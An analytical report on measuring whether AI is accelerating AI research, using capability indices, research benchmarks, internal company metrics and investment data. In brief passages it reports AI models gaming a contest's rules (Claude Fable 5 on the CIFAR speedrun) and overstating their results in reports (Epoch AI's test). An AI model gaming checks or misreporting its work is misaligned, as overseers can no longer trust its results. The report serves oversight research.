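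### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure capability, gets round saturation because it does not depend on any one test. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness together, using the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still distinguish between models. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

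This makes the ECI better suited than any single test to measuring the rate of progress, but the meaning of an ECI point depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the index may also be biased towards linear trends. People design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks. If the index does have this bias, it could understate a real acceleration.

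### The jump at Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a trend for its own models, using its own version of the ECI. This version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier models and a steeper one to the later models, and tried two break points between them.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
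|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows use the same models and scores. If a panel had set its trigger at twice the earlier pace, the pace in the first row would have fallen just short of the trigger, and the pace in the second would have been more than double it.

The second figure rests almost entirely on two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. Over that gap, a one-point error in either score changes the slope by about 6 points a year, more than a third of the old slope. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later, the slope after the break would have been about a third lower and the ratio about 2.9 instead of 4.28. Companies choose launch dates for many reasons unrelated to the pace of research, and a company could also time a launch to stay below a trigger.

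Claude Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos, too soon to show whether Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error, while Mythos was 5.8 points above. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos, so it did not advance the frontier and was left out of the slope calculation. The choice of models therefore matters as much as the choice of break point, since tracking only the best model would have shown a break that tracking the Opus series would not.

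METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data on models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz adds that newly added internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. An outside panel that could see only released models would therefore have had weaker evidence of acceleration than the company had.

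dprkay re-plotted METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. With the slope changing only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. So even after half a year of further models, reasonable choices still put the ratio on either side of two once the interval is taken seriously. dprkay puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, almost exactly what Anthropic had found in April with the break at Opus 4.5. The 67.4 did not last. Nobody could have known in April which row of the table would hold up, and a panel would have had to wait several months to find out.

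A slope also doesn't show what caused it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a trigger of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. It requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread that began that year and was still running after METR's assessment, points out that the industry-wide ECI frontier roughly doubled its slope in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem step by step. A trigger that required only twice the earlier pace, with no condition on the cause, would have fired then, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research.

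nostalgebraist goes on to argue that the 2024 break belonged mainly to OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's, in late 2025, may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later. Each company doubled its slope once, but the industry's frontier has not doubled twice. This fits the time horizon, whose doubling time in November was no shorter than METR's figure for models since 2024. Against it, METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing AI research, partly on evidence that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The benchmark slopes by themselves are compatible with either account. They do show that a panel must decide beforehand whether it is measuring one company or the frontier of the whole industry, since in 2026 the two gave different answers.

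### Tests of research skill

If slopes cannot identify the cause, tests of AI research itself might help. Three of them from 2025 and 2026 point in different directions.

PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent has ten hours to improve a small base model on one of seven tests, which include competition mathematics, programming and health questions. In early 2026, the best agent's reported average was about 23%, against 51% for the versions released by the models' own developers. This is a demanding comparison for the agent because the developers had far more time and computing power. Since then, an AI has post-trained one of OpenAI's own models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports.

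*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at designing and interpreting experiments separately from skill at running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carried over to a company's own research, using the model for this work would ease a compute bottleneck, because it would need less than half the experimental compute that human experts would.

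In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI set a harder problem by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data included information about the method. This kind of test no longer shows whether a model can invent a method once that method is in its training data.

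Part of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks measure different skills. PostTrainBench rewards the competent use of known methods, TasteVal rewards choosing informative experiments, and Epoch AI's test requires a new idea. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar gap when it gave agents a research task without internet access. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

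The human baselines also differ. TasteVal compared AI with recruited experts working on set tasks. Epoch AI's test compared it with a method that had already succeeded, presumably one of many that researchers in the field had tried. Most human researchers, given the same problem and budget, might also fall well short of that method. So the 15% and the 2% are poor evidence that AI is worse than a typical researcher, but fairly good evidence that AI could not yet replace the field's best ideas. The models differ too, since Opus 5.5 was not one of the two that Epoch AI tested without knowledge of the method.

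By Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't speed up limit how much research as a whole can accelerate, so a panel looking for evidence of full automation should give more weight to the tests that AI still fails. For an earlier threshold, such as a doubling of the pace of research, the tests that AI does well on matter more, because better experiments could speed up research while people still supplied the new ideas.

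### High scores and useful work

AI companies improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a program can check the answer. Benchmark designers also prefer such tasks because they can be scored automatically, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are often the ones models are trained on most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all mainly about programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly targeted. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no comparable acceleration on a fourth metric, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend.

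Training that rewards a score can also teach a model to get the score without doing the task as intended. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a small research contest in which models modify a neural network so that it learns to recognise images with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 did best both at the task and at gaming its rules. A panel that saw only the score could not tell whether a model had done the task or gamed the rules, so someone has to inspect the runs, as METR does.

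The gap is largest in work that needs judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, as METR itself does. METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in software, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, since code can pass every check and still not be good enough to use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress, so a level trigger set on benchmark tasks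 could fire that much too early if the panel cared about real research.

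## What can measurements inside AI companies show?

AI companies can observe actual AI research, which benchmarks only imitate. Anthropic argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

Such evidence should also come earlier. Staff get a new model before customers do, and if it speeds up their research, outsiders see the first sign only in the scores of a later model. Anthropic's code output gives a rough idea of how much earlier the evidence could come. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed the figures in July 2026. He notes that the average contributor added 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, and 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026. He links the later figure to Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and published the code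 figures in June, at least two months after the quarter ended.

However, a company can produce more code without doing more research, and nearly every internal measurement has a similar problem. It is fairly easy to count what AI does inside a company, but hard to tell how much sooner the next model arrives because of it.

### What a company could track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which deal with safety and human oversight. Those relevant to the start of an intelligence explosion include tests of research skill, trials that compare people with AI, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, headcount, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending.

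They regard tests as a leading indicator, because a test can show what AI could do for research before a company reorganises its work to use it. A company can also test models it has not released. But real projects have vague goals, slow feedback and colleagues to coordinate with, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Most tests also have the AI work alone, whereas in practice it works with people.

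A comparison trial deals with that last problem by giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. If AI alone does best, people no longer add anything on those tasks, which is about as close as an experiment can come to detecting full automation. If the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something, though the result depends on what the trial's rules let them do. Trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare from year to year because the human participants differ each time. They also become harder to run as AI improves, so the most rigorous method may stop working at about the time a panel needs it. Kwa mentions that developers' preference for working with AI had already prevented METR from measuring uplift in a randomised trial.

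Companies can also measure progress directly by tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If AI were finding better algorithms much faster than people had, the yearly fall should increase sharply and keep increasing. But a company may have to train extra models to calculate this metric, which does not separate better algorithms from better data or from gains that appear only in larger training runs. It also does not measure the best score anyone can reach.

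Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that sorts what is on their screens into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. They would count a large shift from doing the work to directing AI as strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and time use can also shift because a company has changed its priorities.

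Still, time data can show where the bottleneck is, which by Amdahl's law matters more than the average. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention now limits what the company's agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, cites the same study's finding that the agent in an interactive session spends 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person to answer. Faster agents would do little for such a company until it needed fewer answers from people.

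A company may keep hiring researchers until AI can do all of their work, because until then AI can make each remaining researcher more valuable. A panel that waits for headcount to fall could therefore be very late. The mix of staff may change sooner. According to Dominguez, the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, and hiring managers came to put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise. AI agents taking over work once given to junior staff could explain this pattern, but so could a change in strategy or in the labour market.

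The distribution of compute may be the most useful organisational metric. If AI is taking over research, a growing share of a company's computing power should go to running models for its own staff, and this use should grow faster than use by customers. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. OpenAI's share for internal coding, for example, rose 100-fold. However, customer demand and more efficient models also affect the shares, and companies treat these data as highly confidential. Anthropic published data for 13 to 20 July, but one week is too short to show a trend.

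Compute data can also mislead if they cover only some of a company's models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. An observer with data on Astra alone would have wrongly reported a collapse in training.

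Most of these metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. They may also barely move at the critical moment. Suppose AI does 90% of research instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed, making research ten times as fast. Raising AI's share by just five percentage points, to 95%, would double that to twenty times as fast. Chan and colleagues give setting the direction of research as an example of a last human task that could limit overall progress. They propose asking staff how far AI influenced major decisions, such as whether to scale up a training run. That survey might detect a change that a general measure of automation would miss.

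A company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate its automation, and outsiders can rarely check whether it has done so. Even METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its November assessment, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far Claude has automated the company's AI research. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. The scale runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where it needs no human involvement. The levels in between rise through assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI leads, doing most of the task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

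IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level of AI involvement. On this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated at collaboration or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous.

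For a panel that dates the start of an intelligence explosion to full automation, the important number is the share at AL5, which is zero. A large share would be a reason to investigate at once.

The 26% is harder to use. The share of tasks above a cut-off can jump when many tasks sit just below it, so the rise from under 1% may reflect a modest improvement across many tasks. The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it shares with them.

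Having one Claude model grade another's role is cheap and repeatable, but the result could reflect errors that both models share. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor metrics like this one. As a simple check, they could rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

OpenAI published a different set of figures the same month. Until June, its agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI gives no multiple for that increase and notes that its computing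 power had also grown considerably.

An agent-workday measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails counts as much as one that solves a problem. Wilmers and colleagues report a ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour at Anthropic in August. This doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, because the Anthropic figure covers interactive agents and employees across the company, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation. If the six hours include the 80% of each session that agents spend waiting, agents do closer to 1.2 hours of actual work per employee hour.

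OpenAI's data on how often agents succeeded are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still made up very little of the text that agents produced. The agents seem to be working as very capable assistants to a research staff, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

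There was some evidence that AI eased less glamorous work, such as supporting other teams. Researchers posted less in one of the main channels for requesting technical help from other teams. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other system improvements. OpenAI nevertheless cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its metrics, since the tasks that AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

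### How much more researchers get done

To estimate the effect on progress, a panel would first need to know researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output. The easiest method is to ask the people who use the tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

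METR expected this gap because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would take a long time by hand but that the project hardly needs. This adds a lot to speed but little to value. Even the value figures may be too high. In an experiment in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's own staff, who knew of that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Chan and colleagues point out that estimates could also be too low, because once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave the gain out.

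Anthropic's best-known estimate came with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when staff estimated their uplift at a median of 4×. METR says this came from a Slack poll of 130 people. It suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take without AI, which would count the dashboards at the full time they would have taken to build, regardless of their value. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier, smaller Anthropic survey for its framing and coarse questions. It recommends that future surveys ask about value and prioritise the views of managers or productivity researchers over those of the staff whose work is being assessed.

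In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes several meanings of "four times as productive". It could mean that AI helps the company as much as having everyone work four times as fast would. It could mean that AI is worth having four times as many similar employees, a much smaller benefit because extra people have to coordinate and some work can't be split. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess, in the first sense, was about 1.55×. If he had believed the 4× figure in that sense, he would have cut his median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years.

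Kwa avoids opinion by starting from the code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The model lets code replace some other research work. If code can barely replace it, people must be coding at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and they spend the time saved on other work. If code replaces other work easily, they must have moved nearly all their time into coding, and their coding speed must have risen much less. By mathematical coincidence, the uplift is between about 2.75 and 3.1 in both cases.

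The eightfold increase in code is the weak point. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the range was wide. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of about 2. Some of that code may also be of little use. One reader replied to Kwa that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×, and he adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

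### From researcher uplift to overall acceleration

Even an exact figure for uplift would not show whether AI progress had doubled in speed. Faster researchers still share a limited number of chips, so progress speeds up less than the researchers do. The published estimates of how much less differ by more than a factor of ten.

Anthropic wrote in April that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40× if the observed uplift is 4×. Redwood Research estimates that an uplift of around 5× would be enough, and Kwa guesses 3.5×.

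Greenblatt's calculation starts from the speed of research:

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers, C is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows, and R is the resulting speed-up of research. If the stock of chips stays the same, C is 1, so an uplift (L) of 4× makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to research. The other third comes from using more compute for training runs, which he assumes continues to grow at its old pace. Overall acceleration is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. To double overall progress, research must be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 5.3×.

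Kwa uses the same exponent of 0.55 but leaves out the share from training compute, so research only has to double, which takes 3.5×. The two therefore agree about how researchers and chips combine, but differ over whether "progress" means research alone or everything that makes models better. A panel could settle that question in its definition.

A simpler formula, in which overall acceleration equals uplift raised to some power, puts all the estimates on one scale. Each estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling then implies an exponent. The formula is an illustration, not one of the authors' own models. Greenblatt adds training compute separately, and Anthropic has not published its method. The table also includes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which, as Greenblatt understands it, requires about 8× uplift for a doubling.

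| Estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Implied exponent | Pace at 1.55× uplift | Pace at 2.5× uplift | Pace at 4× uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40× | 0.19 | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| AI Futures Project | about 8× | 0.33 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Redwood Research | about 5× | 0.43 | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| Kwa | about 3.5× | 0.55 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.2× |

If the staff's 4× figure were right, progress in spring 2026 would have been either 1.3 times or more than twice its normal pace, depending on the row. With Greenblatt's 1.55×, progress is well below twice its normal pace in every row. A better measurement of uplift could therefore settle the question if uplift is low, but if it is high, a panel would also need to know how tight the bottlenecks are.

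A strict bottleneck can produce a figure like Anthropic's. If researchers' work takes 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 45%, and researchers cannot shorten the wait, then doubling the pace requires an uplift of 11×. If waiting takes just under 49% of the time, the required uplift is about 40×, and if it takes half, no uplift is enough. Greenblatt's formula requires a smaller uplift because it assumes researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing better experiments. The long-standing disagreement over how well labour can replace compute therefore has a very large effect on the required uplift.

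Greenblatt is "very skeptical" of the 40× figure and thinks such an uplift would much more than double progress. But his own numbers make it less implausible than that suggests. He also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those his method would require uplifts of about 21× and 3.7× to double progress. An exponent of about 0.25 would give 40×. Anthropic may also have defined uplift more loosely, or assumed a lower uplift than its staff reported. If it assumed about 1.5×, ten times that would be 15×, which is within Greenblatt's range. He asks Anthropic to publish its modelling or have outsiders review it. Unless it does, it is hard to see how a panel could rely on the company's conversion.

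Kwa raises another problem with any threshold that counts only the acceleration due to AI, which is that it leaves out the effect of growing computing power. Computing power has been tripling each year. Suppose it grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5×. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra computing power would multiply research output by about 2.5 and the uplift would double it, so research would go about five times as fast when the AI-driven part reached its threshold of two. Capabilities might not improve five times as fast, because some of the effort would go into problems that had become harder. But people trying to keep up with AI would have to deal with the combined pace, regardless of how much of it AI had caused.

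## What can investment figures show?

AI investment is the second kind of evidence on MacAskill's list. Listed companies have to publish their spending every quarter, so a panel could follow much of it without confidential data. But the money buys inputs to AI research, namely chips, staff and electricity, which speed up progress whether or not AI systems do any of the research.

### The main measures

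Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips in them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capex reported by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates that, over a longer period, capex by the largest data-centre owners, or hyperscalers, has grown about 70% a year.

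These totals are rough. Some companies count finance leases (long-term rentals that resemble purchases) and others don't, so Epoch AI rebuilds the figures from company filings. Some of the money has little to do with AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud division. Delivery delays can also change a total. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because of late deliveries of outside capacity, but *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes its finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

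Dividing AI investment by GDP shows how much further it can grow. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, or 3% of US GDP, though the spending is worldwide. If AI spending kept growing by 70% a year and the world economy by 3%, it would reach a tenth of world output in less than five years. Growth in spending therefore has to slow fairly soon unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

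Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the consensus forecast rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays close to that level until 2030. Growth of 70% a year in 2029 would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than the same growth in 2026, because by 2029 AI would probably have to be earning enough to pay for the spending.

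Computing power is a more direct measure of research than spending is. Epoch AI measures it in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million units sold, and that OpenAI's portion grew about fourfold, to 1.7 million. Epoch expected similar growth rates in 2026. Anthropic's accounts offer a partial check. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, the company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Higher prices account for some of that increase. The hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May, and Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

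Much of this computing power serves customers. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. Training runs are also a poor proxy for research. Epoch AI found that three developers spent less than half of their research compute money on the final runs that produced their models.

A company can gain research capacity by renting existing hardware, which adds nothing to the world's total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its rival xAI. If Anthropic had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the deal increased its computing capacity by as much as 30%.

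### Spending with and without a feedback loop

Suppose a panel declared that an intelligence explosion had started when investment passed some threshold. The next table shows what would happen for each combination of spending and feedback.

| | No feedback loop | Feedback loop under way |
|---|---|---|
| Investment rising | More chips speed up progress without help from AI. The threshold gives a false alarm. | The threshold gives the right answer, but on a date that depends on spending and not on AI's part in research. |
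| Investment flat | Progress continues at its ordinary pace. The threshold correctly gives no signal. | A software-driven explosion runs on existing chips. The threshold misses it. |

Vanguard's figures imply that hyperscaler capex grew 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. This is faster than exponential growth, the pattern some researchers look for in AI progress itself. A trigger set at 50% annual capex growth would have given a false alarm in 2024, as would one that required the ECI to rise twice as fast as before.

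The bottom-right case probably could not last for several years, because a company whose AI was improving itself would attract all the money it could spend. But on Chan and colleagues' numbers, a tenfold pace arrives about 17 months after full automation, and big construction projects take longer than that. For example, Meta will not start paying to lease two data centres it is helping to finance until 2028 and 2029.

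Contracts would change sooner than construction. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of purchase commitments. Anthropic's commitments and leases, including some signed after September, came to about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. A sudden jump in such commitments would be worth a panel's attention, though it would show what managers expected to need rather than what their AI systems had done.

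### From salaries to computing

If AI systems take over research, companies should spend relatively less on people and more on the chips that run the AI. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending:

capital share = (compute costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

Total research spending includes salaries, compute and everything else. Unlike total spending, the ratio doesn't rise just because a company raises more money and expands everything in proportion. But it can rise for other reasons, such as larger training runs, more expensive chips and waste.

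The hypothetical company in the next table starts with a research budget of $10 billion. "AI labour" means the compute used to run AI systems as researchers and programmers, not the compute for the experiments and training runs they work on.

| | Staff ($bn) | AI labour ($bn) | Experiments and training ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Capital share | AI's share of labour spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
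| Start | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 60% | 11% |
| Everything doubles | 8 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 60% | 11% |
| Larger training runs | 4 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 20 | 80% | 11% |
| AI replaces half the staff | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 80% | 56% |

Total spending does not change in the one case where AI takes over research. The capital share changes by the same amount as when the company only trains bigger models, so only the last column distinguishes the two cases. Chan and colleagues ask for this breakdown of spending into people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour because researchers also need it to estimate the returns to research effort.

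No outsider can fill in such a table for a leading company. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs comes closest, with $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for staff. Leaving aside other research costs, the capital share was 59% if all employees count as research staff, and 74% if half the staff costs were for research. The same calculation, counting all staff, gives 75% for MiniMax and 72% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers, using data for only part of 2025. The uncertainty about who counts as a researcher is therefore about as large as the differences between the companies. Sacra's summary of Anthropic's 2026 accounts combines compute for customers with compute for other purposes, so it can't support even a rough update.

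To make the shift visible, each company would have to disclose, every quarter and by the same definitions:

- the cost of its research staff, including pay in shares;
- compute for training runs and for experiments, separately;
- compute for AI systems that do research work, valued at what it costs the company and not at customer prices;
- the same compute in chip-hours, so that price changes don't look like changes in use.

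Most of this is ordinary accounting. Chan and colleagues note that companies already track research spending for tax purposes and that standard tax definitions could make the figures comparable. They consider the capital share less commercially sensitive than the distribution of compute, and suggest that governments collect both confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

Even with full disclosure, spending figures would be an imperfect measure of automation because they depend on prices. An AI system that did a researcher's job for a hundredth of the salary would hardly show up in the figures, however much work it did. If AI makes the remaining researchers more valuable, their pay may also rise, holding down the capital share even as automation spreads. Meta's "enormous compensation packages" for top researchers, as Epoch AI calls them, would have had that effect. Chip-hours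 therefore matter, and a panel should read the spending mix alongside measures of the work AI does.

A company's own accounts are too narrow a measure for a hardware-driven explosion. Money paid to a chipmaker counts as capital in the buyer's accounts, but part of it pays the chipmaker's engineers. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which would show how far a process could sustain itself with no human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

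### Share prices as forecasts

Spending figures describe the past, whereas a share price reflects what investors think a company will earn. Investors have a strong reason to notice an intelligence explosion before others do, so AI companies' shares might soar well before a panel had finished collecting data. Anthropic's stock-market listing first let investors trade its shares on a public exchange. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, so buyers could have known that they might be betting on it.

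Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed the first day 17% higher, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). In about two weeks, Anthropic's implied value went from $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $1.75 trillion, back below $1.5 trillion, and up to nearly $2.2 trillion.

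It is hard to believe that the chance of an intelligence explosion changed that much in a fortnight. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, and a price set by trading in a small part of the shares can swing widely. But even a calm price would be hard to interpret. In the simplest model,

price = p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₀

where p is the probability of an explosion, V₁ is what the company would be worth if one happened, and V₀ is what it would be worth otherwise. Suppose V₀ is $1 trillion and V₁ is $10 trillion. A rise in the price from $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion then means that p went from about 6% to 13%. With a V₁ of $5 trillion, p went from 13% to 30%. Or p stayed at 5% and investors simply raised their estimate of the ordinary business by about two-thirds. The price is one number and the model has three unknowns.

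It is also unclear whether V₁ would be high. In an explosion, a government might take control of the company, or competition might pass the gains to customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public-benefit purpose. If a declared start triggered a pause, as in MacAskill's plan, investors who saw the threshold approaching might sell.

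AI progress can also hurt shareholders in more ordinary ways. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% on 29 October, about $500 billion, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum reports fears that AI was hurting its search business, so a panel would have been wrong to treat the fall as bad news for AI.

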